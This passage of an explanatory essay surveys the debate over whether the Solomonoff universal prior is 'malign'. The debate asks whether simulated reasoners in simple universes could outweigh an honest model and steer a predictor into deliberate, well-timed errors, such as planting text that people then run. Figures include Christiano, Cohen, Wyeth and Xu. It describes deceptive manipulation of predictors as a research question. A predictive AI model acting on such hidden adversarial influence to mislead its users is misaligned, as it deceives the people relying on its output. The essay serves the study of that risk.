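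Dai adds that, for this to work, civilisations like Adversaria's must not be much rarer than civilisations like Predictoria's. He needs a civilisation that reaches our stage to be fairly likely to go on to build such simulations. He thinks the number of simulations each successful civilisation can run more than makes up for the civilisations that build none. He also argues that the lead would last, because once the simulators have interfered with a replica, they can shut it down and use the computers for a new one that has seen no interference.

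The factor of a trillion is the most doubtful part. A reply under Wyeth's post denies that a civilisation gets a trillion times the weight by running a trillion simulations instead of one, and whether it does depends on how the pointer works. If a program finds a replica by coordinates in space and time, then the coordinates of any of the trillion replicas will do, and their weights add up. If the program instead finds the simulations and takes number n, then specifying n takes 40 bits, which cancels the gain. Christiano has claimed only that copying the data to many places raises the weight in proportion *for many kinds of rules*. The replicas also have to be of the right planet. If the inhabitants of Adversaria spread their trillion simulations over a billion different planets, each planet gets 1,000 of them, and the lead falls from 40 bits to 10, because picking one planet out of a billion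 takes 30 bits.

A commenter on the same post raised a case in which the two programs share even their starting conditions. The reasoners could live in our distant future and look up what people once fed into their predictors. A program that contains them must include our universe, as the honest model does, so the comparison depends only on the bridge rules. With the figures from the table, the simulators' program outweighs the honest model if specifying a channel that they control takes fewer than 327 − 30 − 10 = 287 bits.

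In his exchange with Cohen, Christiano gave invented figures for the same comparison within one physics. He supposed that a fraction 2^(−1000) of all the ways to read bits out of a universe pick out a particular camera. Perhaps 2^(−600) pick out the highest-energy events in the universe's history, which an advanced civilisation could arrange to carry a message. That would put the reasoners ahead by 400 bits, minus the bits needed to account for the target and for willingness. He was confident that the gap is very large. He thought one small effect favoured the camera, which comes earlier in history, when less is going on, so a rule like "find some interesting structure and read from it" would find it more easily.

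### The planet and its predictor

In April 2025 Wyeth reduced the question to comparing the length of the laws of Adversaria with the length of a pointer to one planet and its predictor. He had at first rejected Christiano's argument because the inhabitants of Adversaria also need a pointer to the planet, but he later decided that theirs can be much shorter. They want to influence decision-makers, so they consider only planets with life and can leave out most of the pointer. The universal prior does not favor planets with life, so observations from inside a star or a random cloud of dust are perfectly natural under it.

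The crude coordinates from earlier show how many bits this could save. The observable universe has room for about 4 × 10^59 volumes the size of the Earth, so 198 of the 327 bits specify the planet. The other 129 specify a cubic metre on it and a second in the history of the universe. If a million planets in the observable universe have life, picking one of them takes only 20 bits, so the reasoners save 178 bits before they start looking for a predictor. That is more than the 128 bits needed for the world in the Game of Life estimate, but far less than an 8,000-bit world would need.

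But Wyeth also gives a reason to think that the reasoners' lead can't be large. Suppose Adversaria has short laws and intelligent life eventually fills it. Then those laws allow a short description of intelligence as the thing that takes over Adversaria. An honest model could use that description to find our planet. It would include Adversaria's laws, as the simulator hypothesis does, plus some extra bits for "now find something like this in the other universe". So the honest model's pointer to the planet can't be much longer than Adversaria's laws. Wyeth concludes that Adversaria "doesn't drastically beat out alternatives a priori", and he guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

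How reassuring this is depends on the length of the extra step. Recognising in our universe the kind of thing that fills Adversaria may take a few bits or a few hundred. That step only locates life, so the honest model needs more code to find the predictor and the data fed into it. The reasoners in Adversaria find these themselves, without any further code.

### Sampling important situations without simulating anyone

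*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, *AI Magazine*, November 2025) makes the same objection more directly. It argues that a very capable system trained to imitate humans would be unlikely to cause human extinction, and it rebuts six arguments to the contrary. One of these is Christiano's, which it calls the "Cartesian Demon Argument" after the demon that Descartes imagined feeding him false experiences.

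Cohen and Hutter accept that Christiano's hypothesis is coherent. They dispute how plausible a good predictor would find it. In their reconstruction, the hypothesis is that intelligent beings have been sampling a random "important and exploitable" system for a while, and that the system they happened to sample was certain human behaviour on Earth. The expensive part is the luck. Whatever distribution the beings sample from, there is also a program that samples from that distribution directly, and it needs no beings. The article compares three explanations of the same human data:

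- The direct explanation describes how Earth works and then where on Earth the data come from.
- The sampling explanation describes what an important and exploitable world is, then which of these worlds is Earth, then where on Earth the data come from.
- The explanation with beings is the same as the sampling explanation, except that it replaces the description of importance with simulated beings, who do one of the things that such beings supposedly do.

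The sampling explanation makes the full anthropic update, so it saves as much on location as the reasoners do. It also counts as an honest model, because it contains nobody with a reason to make a deliberate error. If it is shorter than the explanation with beings, the large savings on location in the table above apply to both and cancel, and the simulators lose their only way to get more weight than the honest model.

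Cohen and Hutter give three reasons to think the honest model is shorter. The simulated beings' behaviour doesn't follow from their intelligence alone. The beings would also have to pursue a somewhat impractical plan with an extremely abstract payoff, and not mind that it takes a lot of resources, might be futile, and can never be checked for success. Specifying all of this takes extra bits. They also argue that if the explanation with beings were the simpler one, we should believe it about ourselves, and conclude that something like Descartes' demon has been feeding us observations all our lives.

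The article also says that Christiano's argument starts with a mistake. He observed that a description of the camera's location is long enough to leave "room for improvement", and then proposed the reasoners as the improvement. Cohen and Hutter reply that the reasoners must also guess the right location, and are unlikely to, for exactly the same reason. They report that Christiano once did not object to this point, and that they have struggled in later conversations to find out whether he accepts it.

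The charge of a mistake holds only if the reasoners are compared with the sampling explanation, not the direct one. A program that finds the sensor by coordinates must spend enough bits to specify the full location, while the reasoners choose from a much shorter list. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore requires the sampling explanation to exist as a short program. If "important and exploitable" has no short definition, the honest model has to use coordinates, and the reasoners still save bits on the location.

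It also isn't clear that we would have to believe in the demon. Wyeth explains why a universal prior might give it more weight than a person should. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, so we aren't surprised that our observations come from a brain on an inhabited planet. A universal prior doesn't include this knowledge, so running in a robot would count as surprising under it. The reasoners would explain something that we don't think needs explaining. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, makes a similar diagnosis in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Her criticism applies to any Cartesian learner, meaning one whose hypotheses describe its own stream of observations and don't represent the learner as part of the world. In her illustration, wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. The being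 finds that the world's laws can be explained without simulators. But the idea that somebody is simulating its point of view explains very well why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea.

### Writing "important" down, or growing it

The dispute between Christiano and Cohen comes down to how many bits it takes to define importance. The sampling program and the reasoners need the same number of bits to choose our data from the list of important data. Beyond that, the sampling program needs code that defines the list, while the reasoners need bits for their world, their channel and their willingness to use it. On the Game of Life guess, those three came to 138 bits, so the sampling program would need to define importance in about 17 bytes to match them.

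The phrase "important decision" is short in English because English speakers already know what it means. A program has to contain a test that works on any simulated universe. The test must find somebody who makes predictions with a universal prior, determine that something of consequence depends on those predictions, and extract the exact bits that went into the predictor. Christiano points out that even referring to the prior takes many bits. Every machine has a different universal prior, so a program that spells out one of them will usually have the wrong one. It would have to refer to whichever prior the people in the simulated universe use. He doubts that this could take fewer bits than picking out some arbitrary feature of a rich universe that its inhabitants can control, though he concedes that it might.

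Reasoners who evolve in a simple world already have a concept of importance. They want influence, so they look for places where they can get it. The program therefore doesn't need to include a definition of importance.

An online commenter also argued that if predicting a certain string is very useful, there should be a simple reason why, and that reason should give a way to compute the string without any agents. Christiano disagreed, again because an important camera is no simpler to locate than an unimportant one. He thought that knowing which things matter was by itself worth about 50 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a quadrillion. He agreed that any honest competitor would have to make the anthropic update to have a chance, and that the answer depends entirely on the constants.

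Christiano's 2016 post gives a general reason to expect the constants to favour the reasoners. The sampling program has to run other programs, so it must contain an interpreter for the machine's language written in that same language. Christiano thinks that even simple interpreters are much longer than the simplest universes that can be written in it. Cohen replies that the reasoners face this overhead as well. Any universe with advanced life can support general computation, so universes that organise themselves into simple computations should be at least as common as universes that organise themselves into life. The interpreter would then take fewer bits to specify than Christiano supposes. The test for importance would still be missing, and it is hard to see what would cause a lifeless computation to arrive at it.

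In 2021 Cohen gave a numerical best guess for each step, along with a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the figure he would give after working on it for an hour.

| Step | Best guess (bits) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A world in which reasoners emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has printed nothing before they are ready | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
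| They decide to imitate important targets | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to err deliberately | 5 | 1–12 |
| **All five steps** | **96** | |
| **A program that samples important targets directly** | **30** | 18–100 |

The gap of 66 bits gives the hostile reasoners about 1/(7 × 10^19) of the direct program's weight. After some discussion, Cohen lowered his guess for controlling the output to 25 bits, which narrows the gap to 51 bits. But his ranges are wide enough to reverse the result. At the ends that most favour the reasoners, the five steps take 47 bits and the direct program takes 100, which would put the reasoners ahead by 53 bits.

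Christiano objected to several rows. The two decisions add up to 20 bits, or one civilisation in a million making the attempt, which he found surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He also thought the first three rows had the wrong competitor. The direct program scans possible universes for important predictors. A similar program could scan them for whatever pattern is easiest to recognise, and the reasoners would know this and put their data in that pattern. The people in the sealed room didn't build their sensor to be easy to find. Christiano therefore expects that for every program that finds important data, there is a simpler one that finds data planted by reasoners. Cohen's preliminary view was that the two kinds of scan differ by at most 8 to 15 bits. That is small next to the other figures in the exchange, and close to the number of bits the reasoners would need for willingness.

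Whichever side is right, the answer will be much the same for every important prediction. The description length needed to pick out a particular target cancels in the comparison, so it doesn't matter whether the data come from the sealed room or from somewhere else. Christiano concluded that if a channel controlled by reasoners has a shorter description than "an important prediction", then reasoners control all the important predictions. If its description is longer, they control at most a tiny fraction, unless the two lengths are very close.

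### A megabyte of evidence

Xu also makes an argument that seems to avoid the need for careful counting. When somebody uses a universal prior for an important decision, the data they condition on will show that they are using it, on a particular machine, for something that matters. Few programs simulate universes, few universes have observers, and few of those observers make such decisions in this way. Xu therefore thinks that the data must contain at least a megabyte of information, and that the programs that fit the data must be at least a million bytes long. A universe with reasoners takes only 10 to 1,000 of these bytes, which leaves the rest for details that make its inhabitants more likely to care about this particular decision. He acknowledges "some cart-horse issues" with the estimate.

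The conclusion doesn't follow, because the length of the data puts no such limit on the length of the program. A short program can print a megabyte of text, and a program that simulates our universe from its beginning produces every text that people have written, though finding a given text in the output requires knowing its location. The part of the data that no law or simple starting condition explains sets a minimum length for the program. Some of this part may come from chance events in physics. If so, a program for our universe needs a random seed, a string of bits that fixes how those events turned out.

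A random seed in the human's answers lowers the weights of the honest model and the hostile program by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If the answers depend on 8 million bits of pure chance, the honest model must contain those bits, which multiplies its weight by 2^(−8,000,000). The simulated reasoners must reproduce the same answers, and because no law determines the bits, they have to guess them. They guess correctly with probability 2^(−8,000,000), which reduces the weight of their program equally.

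Having many bits available does not by itself help the reasoners. Suppose that 100 more bits of description produce a universe whose inhabitants are especially interested in the sealed room. Those bits, which the honest model does not need, divide the universe's weight by 2^100. They help the reasoners only if they make the inhabitants more than 2^100 times as likely to broadcast this room's data.

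One part of the megabyte does favour the reasoners. They can skip universes without observers, and histories in which nobody ever builds a predictor. The reasoners need no extra bits for whatever information the data contain on those points, while the honest model has to encode it in its seed and its location. This is the anthropic update again, with more terms included. The table above omits these terms because nobody has a figure for them. Cohen and Hutter's sampling program would save the same number of bits.

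### How far apart the estimates are

Cohen's best guesses in 2021 put the weight ratio between 2^(−66) and 2^(−51). Discussing learners in general, he also gave a version of the objection that a hostile predictor must be longer than an honest one, because the part of the hostile program that computes the truth is itself an honest model and should be shorter than the whole. Christiano replied that a subroutine can be longer than the program that contains it, because a program can generate the text of a second program and then run it. If that text is long and regular, the generating program may be much shorter. A critic could say that the honest side should also be able to use this generator. Christiano thinks this is the point in dispute, and says he spends most of his time on it.

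At the other extreme, Christiano has given significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more, which is about 10^30, and said he believed Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, held the same view. This isn't his best guess, but a ratio that large would rule out any method that needs resources in proportion to the ratio, such as some schemes for asking the human whenever the hypotheses disagree. He argues that if a model takes a trillion bits to describe, 100 bits is one part in ten billion, and it would be a remarkable coincidence for the shortest honest model and the shortest hostile one to match that closely. This makes a large gap likely but doesn't show which of the two is shorter. For that, Christiano relies on the argument about simple universes.

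Kosoy's position has varied. In the comments under her review, she describes hostile hypotheses as "astronomically" more likely for a Cartesian learner, because they explain many bits that the true hypothesis leaves unexplained. In a discussion with Christiano, she said that the ratio is large if treating our universe as a simulation makes its laws much shorter, but that in that case we are almost certainly inside a simulation and AI risk is the least of our troubles. Otherwise, she said, the ratio shouldn't be large. Christiano disagreed. He said that the simplest algorithm that predicts well might reason about which parts of reality matter, and that he could use such an algorithm without believing that reality works that way. Kosoy's conditional would hold if the prior that people write down closely matched their actual beliefs, but Christiano thinks it won't.

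Xu and Wyeth fall between these extremes. Xu thinks it "quite likely" that reasoners control a non-trivial fraction of the prior, after conditioning on an important decision and a particular machine. Wyeth doesn't expect them to have a drastic advantage.

Cohen's first best guess, 2^(−66), is 166 bits below the 2^100 that Christiano treats as a serious possibility, a factor of about 10^50. This gap is small compared with Xu's range for the length of the simulating world alone, which spans 7,920 bits.

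## Whether the simulated reasoners could and would try

In 2021, Cohen assigned hostile reasoners a penalty of 96 bits, 60 of them for what the inhabitants of the simulated world manage to do and choose to do. Other critics think the argument fails altogether at this step, because the reasoners couldn't steer the prior or would have no reason to. There is no experimental evidence on any of this, so one can only weigh the reasoning.

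### Reaching a channel

The bridge rules with the most weight read from the simplest places, which the reasoners may be unable to influence. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives two examples. Most of our universe lies outside humanity's light cone, the region that a signal from Earth could reach, so we could never write anything there. In the Game of Life, the simplest rule reads one cell from the first tick, long before anyone exists to control it. A program with that rule produces meaningless output and is ruled out when it fails to match the data.

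Xu, following Christiano, replies that the honest model has the same problem. A rule that reads one person's typing must also start at a particular time and place, and the simplest ways of reading our universe miss that typing too. The reasoners' channel only has to be simple compared with other rules that predict the human equally well. Awkward channels therefore add bits on both sides of the weight ratio.

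Wyeth's post raises a narrower version, which it credits to Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. If life takes very long to evolve, the rule has to skip an enormous stretch of time, and specifying when to start may take many bits. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions, but the start date must also fall after the reasoners have taken control and before their world runs down. A date like 10^30 ticks has a short description and is probably late enough. The busy beaver numbers, which are the longest times that halting programs of a given size can run, also have short descriptions for their size, but they soon exceed the lifespan of any civilisation that lives on finite energy. The number of bits needed looks modest unless evolution is so slow that only numbers of that kind are late enough.

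A channel can also change too fast. "Read this cell at every tick" is a short rule, but nobody living in the Game of Life could simulate Earth quickly enough to work out each bit before its tick. They could compute the whole message beforehand and play it back, though Xu acknowledges that a world's physics may not let anyone set a cell to an arbitrary value at every tick. The reasoners would then use the simplest channel they can control, perhaps the same cell read every thousandth tick, which takes roughly ten more bits to specify.

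Cohen raised a harder problem in his exchange with Christiano. He pictured a machine that runs the simulated world on work tapes and prints on a separate, write-only output tape. Nothing in the world depends on the output tape, so the inhabitants can never find out which events make the machine print. For every machine that prints 1 in some situation, an equally simple one prints 0. Cohen concluded that intelligence gives the reasoners no advantage, because nobody can guess an unknowable quantity better than its probabilities allow.

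Christiano answered that the reasoners don't need to know which state of the output channel the machine reads as 1. Suppose the sensor has recorded the string x, and the reasoners want the people outside to expect a 1 next. They write x followed by 1. If the machine reads the channel the other way round, it prints the opposite of x, which conflicts with the data and rules the program out. Any program that survives therefore prints their 1 as a 1. The reasoners lose one bit to this uncertainty, but so does the honest model, since a program that reads the sensor must also settle which state counts as 1.

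Cohen also doubted simple channels because, he argued, if the output came from a simple spot, a much simpler program could print the same bits without simulating a world. The output of any world with a lot of posterior weight must therefore reflect that world's complexities. This argument holds for a spot that only the laws of physics affect, but once the reasoners write a human's answers there, no such simpler program can print the same bits. Cohen came to accept that the inhabitants have some control, though he thought it slight. The channel objections are reasons to think the attempt would be difficult, but neither side has shown that it would be too difficult to be worthwhile.

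### The cost in computing

The universal prior doesn't penalise running time, but the people inside a world have limited computing power. To find targets, they have to simulate many other universes, and they may have to study their own closely to find its channels. One early critic of Christiano's 2016 post thought they would gain little influence over our beliefs in return, and might prefer to use their computers for something they value, such as running happy copies of themselves.

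Xu replies that the resources needed are largely fixed, while the number of worlds to influence is large. Christiano adds that poor civilisations don't matter if a few very rich ones take an interest. The 1% lottery that he described would also cut the resources a civilisation expects to use by a factor of 100. Cohen compares this to buying a $100 pair of shoes with a probability of 1%, which cuts the expected price to $1 but also cuts the chance of owning the shoes to 1%. But influence isn't proportional to weight, so the lottery sacrifices little influence only if the simulator hypotheses already far outweigh the honest model. If they outweigh it by 1,000 to one, they hold 99.9% of the posterior. They still hold 99.8% if their inhabitants try only half the time, and 91% with a 1% lottery. If they had started level with the honest model, the lottery would have cut their share from 50% to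 1%.

Christiano thinks matching the exact data would take the most computation. General reasoning may tell a civilisation which worlds contain predictors, but predicting one human's words may require an exact simulation of that human's history. He granted that this could leave the true universal prior harmless once it is conditioned on real data. In the sealed room example, a civilisation that gets the broad course of our history right but the typing errors wrong has its program ruled out. A civilisation on an infinite Game of Life grid with unlimited time could simulate our whole universe from its laws. A civilisation with resources like ours could not, and nobody knows whether it could predict the typing errors with less computation.

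### Predicting a prior that nobody can compute

In 2024, nostalgebraist raised an objection that the standard presentations of the argument had passed over. No program can compute the universal prior exactly, so the simulated reasoners, who live inside programs, can't use it or simulate anyone who does. Their intended victims must therefore either live in a world that no program can simulate or use a computable substitute for the prior. If they use a substitute, the reasoners' conduct still affects the universal prior, but the decisions the reasoners care about depend on the substitute.

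nostalgebraist gave two reasons to think that they couldn't steer the substitute. One is a loop. Suppose the substitute works by running programs, including the one that contains the reasoners. To see what the predictor will do, they simulate the laboratory, and within it the predictor, and within that their own world, and so on down. Each layer runs more slowly than the one above, because it also has to run galaxies and programs that are irrelevant to the question. By the time the inner copy of their world reaches the moment when the predictor reads their channel, that moment lies far in their own past, and it's too late to choose what to write.

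The other reason is that people who want answers would build a predictor that favours fast programs. A program that must simulate a universe and wait for life to evolve would have almost no weight in it, so on this view the reasoners can predict the practical method but can't influence it. There is a prior that they can influence, but they can't predict it.

Both reasons reflect a general doubt about whether one item in a search can steer the whole search. If a single program understood the search well enough to control it, one could discard the other programs and consult that one. The argument therefore requires a gap between the computation needed to run a predictor and the computation needed to understand it well enough to steer it. nostalgebraist claimed only that nobody had described such a gap, not that one is impossible.

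Commenters replied that gaps of this kind are common. An expert on a government panel of ten can guess which signals the officials will trust and which weaknesses the other nine have, without building a copy of the government. The other nine can do the same, but one of the ten still wins. Chess programs plan against opponents who are planning against them, and some play well while treating all moves beyond a certain depth as random. Another commenter imagined people who live near the centre of their universe and put up a plaque there. Anyone who simulates that universe and looks at its centre will read the plaque, and the people who wrote it only needed to know about the prior that centres are easy to describe.

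nostalgebraist answered that some approximations go wrong in kind. Air flows past a wing almost as if it had no friction, except in a thin layer at the surface, and a theory that leaves the layer out gets the drag badly wrong however thin the layer is. If the reasoners can only approximate the predictor, then the people they simulate contain a coarser approximation, which contains a coarser one still, and somebody has to show that the errors settle down. A commenter who took the other side agreed that if the problem has this character, Christiano's argument doesn't work. He thought that it probably doesn't, and gave the chess programs as his reason.

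### What the reasoners would need to know

The sealed room gives some idea of what the gap would have to look like. To steer that prediction, the reasoners need to know

- which universal machine the people use, at least well enough to tell that their own world is short on it;
- the million bits that the sensor has recorded;
- where in the data the important answer begins;
- what text the people would accept and run.

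None of these is a value of the universal prior. The reasoners could learn them by simulating the laboratory up to when somebody switches the predictor on. Until then, the laboratory's history contains no output from the predictor, so the loop never starts.

The reasoners face an added difficulty if the data depend on earlier predictions. Suppose people have used the predictor every day for a year, and the human's answers respond to its output. To reproduce the answers, the reasoners must also reproduce the predictions. They can probably do so wherever the predictor was accurate, because its output was then what the human would have said. They are likely to fail where the predictor gave two answers nearly equal probability, or where some other civilisation had already interfered. A learner that acts, receives a human's verdict and acts again resembles this case more than one in which the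 data don't depend on earlier predictions.

The predictor must also give weight to the simulated reasoners' program, which no real predictor could run. In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy argued that it wouldn't have to run the program. A capable learner could reason about which civilisations are common in simple universes and what they would want, and so give weight to a hypothesis about them without simulating anyone. Christiano objected in the same discussion that a learner which finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is making terrible use of its resources. He also said the problem was unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because it arises when a learner is much weaker than the agents inside its own prior, a situation to avoid anyway.

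Uncomputability doesn't refute the claim about the ideal prior. A program that prints the right bits keeps its weight no matter how the reasoners inside it got them, and those reasoners may need only a rough understanding of the target. But uncomputability does undermine the step from the ideal prior to any predictor that people could run, because that step requires reasoners who can understand the predictor with little computation and who also have weight in it.

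### Wanting to influence other worlds

Christiano has sketched how a civilisation might become interested in people who use a universal prior. Its physicists find that a Turing machine with, say, 22 states reproduces all their physics. They see Turing machines as one notation among many, adopted by perhaps one civilisation in a million and with no deep connection to nature. Because their universe is so simple in this particular notation, it looks to them like a hypothesis in somebody's prior. They may then care about the world where people use that prior, and may think it matters more than their own.

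Cohen thought that the simulated reasoners would be afraid to err. If they believe that someone is running their world for its predictions, they would expect a wrong prediction to end it. He allowed 5 bits for deciding to err, which means that in 31 cases out of 32, a civilisation that tries to control its output does so to keep the simulation going. Christiano replied that nobody is running these programs, so an error would not end their world. The fear would make more sense under a practical predictor that runs programs and deletes the ones that fail. Either way, 5 bits are a small part of the total.

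Xu raises a different doubt about motive. If people everywhere work out that the prior is dangerous, nobody will rely on it, so nobody will spend resources on influencing it. nostalgebraist made the same point by asking where the victims are if every civilisation is clever enough to be a swindler. Xu answers that some civilisation may have so much computing power that it acts on a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone thinks of it, before anyone has noticed the danger. Shared caution protects only those who hold back, because anyone who builds the predictor and relies on it becomes a target again.

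### Rival influences

If many civilisations try, their efforts may cancel out. In the version of this objection that Xu considers, equal numbers of reasoners would push a decision each way, and because they would all foresee this, none would try. He replies that a program's weight in the prior falls exponentially with its length, so one simple world may dominate. Civilisations with different aims would also care about different decisions.

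Suppose, though, that 100 worlds of equal weight want different things from the same decision. Xu proposes that each try with probability 1%, so that each gets a hundredth of the influence on average. If they randomize independently, exactly one world tries about 37% of the time, none tries 37% of the time, and two or more try 26% of the time. Each world has to trust the others to hold back too, and for this Xu relies on functional decision theory, a later relative of timeless decision theory.

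If the worlds draw their lotteries from the universal machine's coin flips, all 100 stay in the prior, each at a hundredth of its weight. They still conflict, and the lottery only saves them effort. A lottery settles the conflict better if each world draws it by applying a fixed rule to the details of the decision.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* doubts that such coordination is easy, because civilisations in worlds that can't compute the universal prior may find it hard to reason about one another. Christiano's reply to the general objection doesn't depend on coordination. He argues that if few civilisations interfere, there is plenty of influence to gain for little effort, which attracts more of them. New ones stop joining when the returns no longer justify the effort, and by then, he argues, those interfering already hold most of the weight.

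Disagreement among the reasoners also protects some learners better than others. Suppose simulator hypotheses hold 90% of the weight and the honest model holds 10%. If the human only approves or rejects a plan, and the reasoners split evenly, they give each verdict 45%, and the honest model raises the correct verdict to 55%. A learner that samples a long answer at random gets no such protection, because one of the hostile reasoners writes the answer 90% of the time, however much they disagree.

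A commenter on Wyeth's post objected that the target would learn nothing definite about what the simulators want, because the hypothesis that somebody is simulating us is compatible with every possible set of values. Wyeth answered that if only one world fits the description, Solomonoff induction would predict its values, though working them out might be hard in practice. If many worlds fit, the simulators' values may still have enough in common for them to push the target the same way. The objection matters only where the reasoners influence the target through promises and threats, which the target has to understand. In the sealed room, they write the text they want, and the people outside need not suspect that they exist.

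### Wyeth's list of demands

Wyeth lists six requirements that the argument places on Adversaria, the simulating world, and two on Predictoria, the target. Several of them overlap, so their individual probabilities shouldn't simply be multiplied.

| World | Demand | How it combines with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaria | Its program is short | Shares a single cost with the next three |
| Adversaria | Intelligent life evolves there, without being written into the program | Shared |
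| Adversaria | Life evolves fairly quickly | Shared |
| Adversaria | Its people have a lot of computing power | Shared |
| Adversaria | They care a great deal about influencing other worlds | Multiplies |
| Adversaria | They may have to coordinate with rival worlds | Matters only if many worlds meet the other demands |
| Predictoria | It is computable, and preferably simple | Burdens the honest model too |
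| Predictoria | Its people can reason about Adversaria | Needed only for promises and threats |

Four of the requirements concern the laws and starting state of one world. The argument needs only some simple worlds to satisfy them, and how much they weaken it depends on the total weight of the worlds that satisfy all four. The requirements are also correlated, since laws that allow universal computation probably make both life and computers easier to produce. The speed requirement is harder to meet alongside the others, because a very small starting pattern may take a very long time to produce life.

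Coordination is hard only if rivals are common, and rivals are common only if the other demands are easy to meet, so the difficulty of coordinating and the difficulty of meeting those demands shouldn't both count against the argument at full strength. The objection that our universe may not be computable is weakened in a similar way. If it isn't computable, the reasoners can't simulate it exactly, but no program can be an exact honest model of it either. Simplicity raises a separate problem. Wyeth notes that Adversaria would have to run far more simulations to include a complicated Predictoria.

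If each of the eight demands had even odds of being met, multiplying them would give a probability of one in 256. Treating the four physical demands as one condition, keeping the demand about caring, and setting the other three aside would raise it to one in four. The even odds are only illustrative.

A single probability doesn't fully capture whether simulated civilisations would care enough to try. If only a small fraction care, the argument loses some bits and may well survive. But Wyeth suspects that trying to influence the mathematical multiverse is a philosophical mistake. If it is, and every civilisation notices before it becomes powerful enough to act, then none will have a motive to try, and the argument fails however many are simulated.

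### Refusing to be influenced

Some people think the whole problem belongs to decision theory. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed that a learner should refuse to do what simulators want. Reasoners spend computing power simulating a learner only if they expect to influence it. If it would ignore them, they have no reason to simulate its observations, and the hypothesis that they are doing so loses its weight. The learner's policy would therefore determine how likely it is to be in their simulation.

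The reply was that a learner needs a picture of its situation before it can choose anything, and the prior supplies that picture. Nothing marks a hostile hypothesis as hostile, so to the learner it is an ordinary belief about the world, for instance that nearly every available action leads to disaster. The suspicion that some of its beliefs are hostile is also a belief, so it too would have to come from the prior.

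Each side is right about a different kind of influence. Reasoners who use threats need the learner to give in. If they predict that it won't, they have reason to leave it alone and write something else on their channels. This protection depends on their prediction of the learner's policy, so it works even though the prior is fixed. It doesn't help against deliberately wrong predictions, because a learner that uses a prediction in place of the human's answer has no chance to refuse, unless its policy is to ignore predictions altogether.

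A learner that considers only the effects it causes can also be swayed by promises. Another commenter supposed that 99.9% of a learner's copies live in simulations whose owners reward obedience. A learner that believed this would obey, because obeying brings the reward for most of its copies. Wyeth pointed out that the learner finds out when a promised reward fails to arrive, whereas a threat can stay credible for longer because the punishment is due only if the learner disobeys. The commenter replied that the first request might be for something irreversible, such as handing over all power.

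In the comments on Xu's post, Christiano agrees that ruling out hostile hypotheses probably requires a decision-theoretic approach. He imagines an agent that starts with a utility function and judges its actions by their consequences across all the worlds it cares about. Simulations of the agent may outnumber the original, but if little of value depends on what happens in them, the agent can act as if it were the original. This works only if the utility function doesn't come from the agent's observations. If the agent has to learn its goals from a human, Christiano thinks it is vulnerable again, because the reasoners can also simulate the human and give the simulated human whatever wishes they like.

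## What more feedback rules out and what it cannot

Simulator hypotheses lose weight whenever the human's answer contradicts them, whatever weight they start with, but even a lot of feedback may not remove the danger. The error bound gives some reassurance because it limits the predictor's total mistakes by the length of the program that generates the answers. It doesn't limit when those mistakes happen, so reasoners who make few errors can stay within the bound and still choose when to make them.

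If both sides predict the labels equally well, the ratio of their weights stays the same, even after a million bits from the sensor.

### Spending a lead of 100 bits

Suppose the simulators start with 2^100 times the honest model's weight, a ratio Christiano treats as a serious possibility, and the honest model always gives the human's actual answer probability 1. When the simulators want to mislead the people outside, they give that answer probability 2^(−10), or about one in 1,000. Once the answer comes in, the simulators' weight relative to the honest model falls by a factor of 1,024.

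A program that prints one definite wrong bit is eliminated, but the simulators together lose only 10 bits because their weight is spread across many programs. At each important decision, all but 1/1,024 of that weight may belong to programs that give the wrong answer. The other programs keep copying the human and remain until the next decision.

| Deliberate errors so far | Simulators' weight relative to the honest model | Probability the predictor gives the true label at the next deliberate error |
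|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^100 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2^50 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 2^10 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1 | 50% |
| 11 | 2^(−10) | 99.9% |

The predictor is at least 99.8% sure of the wrong label ten times in a row, and then it is suddenly undecided. Its confidence beforehand gives no sign that the simulators are running out of weight.

The same calculation can be done in bits, with the predictor's loss on a label defined as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave the true label. The first ten errors add 99 bits of loss and the eleventh adds one more, for a total of 100, the logarithm of the starting ratio. In general, simulators who start with a ratio of ε/δ can add at most log₂(1 + ε/δ) bits to the honest model's loss, however many labels arrive. This limit can be far lower than the usual bound, which is the length of the honest model. If that model is a million bits long, the usual bound allows a million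 bits of loss, but simulators with a 100-bit lead can add only 100.

The number of errors a lead allows depends on how sure people want to be before they act. If they act on any label with a probability above 50%, each error uses up just over one bit of the simulators' lead, so a 100-bit lead allows nearly 100 errors. If they require 99%, each error uses up about 6.6 bits, and the same lead allows 15. At 99.9%, it allows ten. In the sealed room, one error is enough, because the people run the program they are given.

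### When the honest model starts ahead

Suppose the honest model has eight times the simulators' weight. At the simulators' first deliberate error, the predictor gives the wrong label a probability of at most 11%, so people who take the more probable label get the right one. The correction then cuts the simulators' weight to 1/8,192 of the honest model's. If the simulators never make a deliberate error, they keep their ninth of the total weight indefinitely.

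People who draw labels at random from the predicted probabilities risk being misled, but the total risk has a fixed limit. The predictor gives the entire true future a probability at least as large as the honest model's share, here 8/9. So if people enter each true label before the next draw, the chance that any draw is ever wrong is at most 1/9, however many times the simulators try. If the honest model is 66 bits ahead, as in Cohen's first estimate, the limit is about one in 7 × 10^19. If the simulators are 100 bits ahead, the same argument guarantees only a 2^(−100) chance of never being misled.

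Feedback helps most in cases between these extremes. If the simulators lead by 10 or 20 bits, one or two corrected errors make the honest model as probable as the simulators, if people survive the errors.

### A dispute about the bound

In 2025, two commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagreed about whether the error bound makes the prior safe. One defended induction over programs of limited length and running time, which keeps a version of the bound. The other pointed out that a time limit excludes any program that simulates our whole universe, so the search would find whatever else works, plausibly a more efficient general learner with its own prior. The defender was content with that, since most sciences also rely on approximations that need little computation, and doubted that a general learner would often be the shortest way to write a particular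 predictor. The critic thought it could be, because a moderately complex world may take more bits to describe than a program that learns about it.

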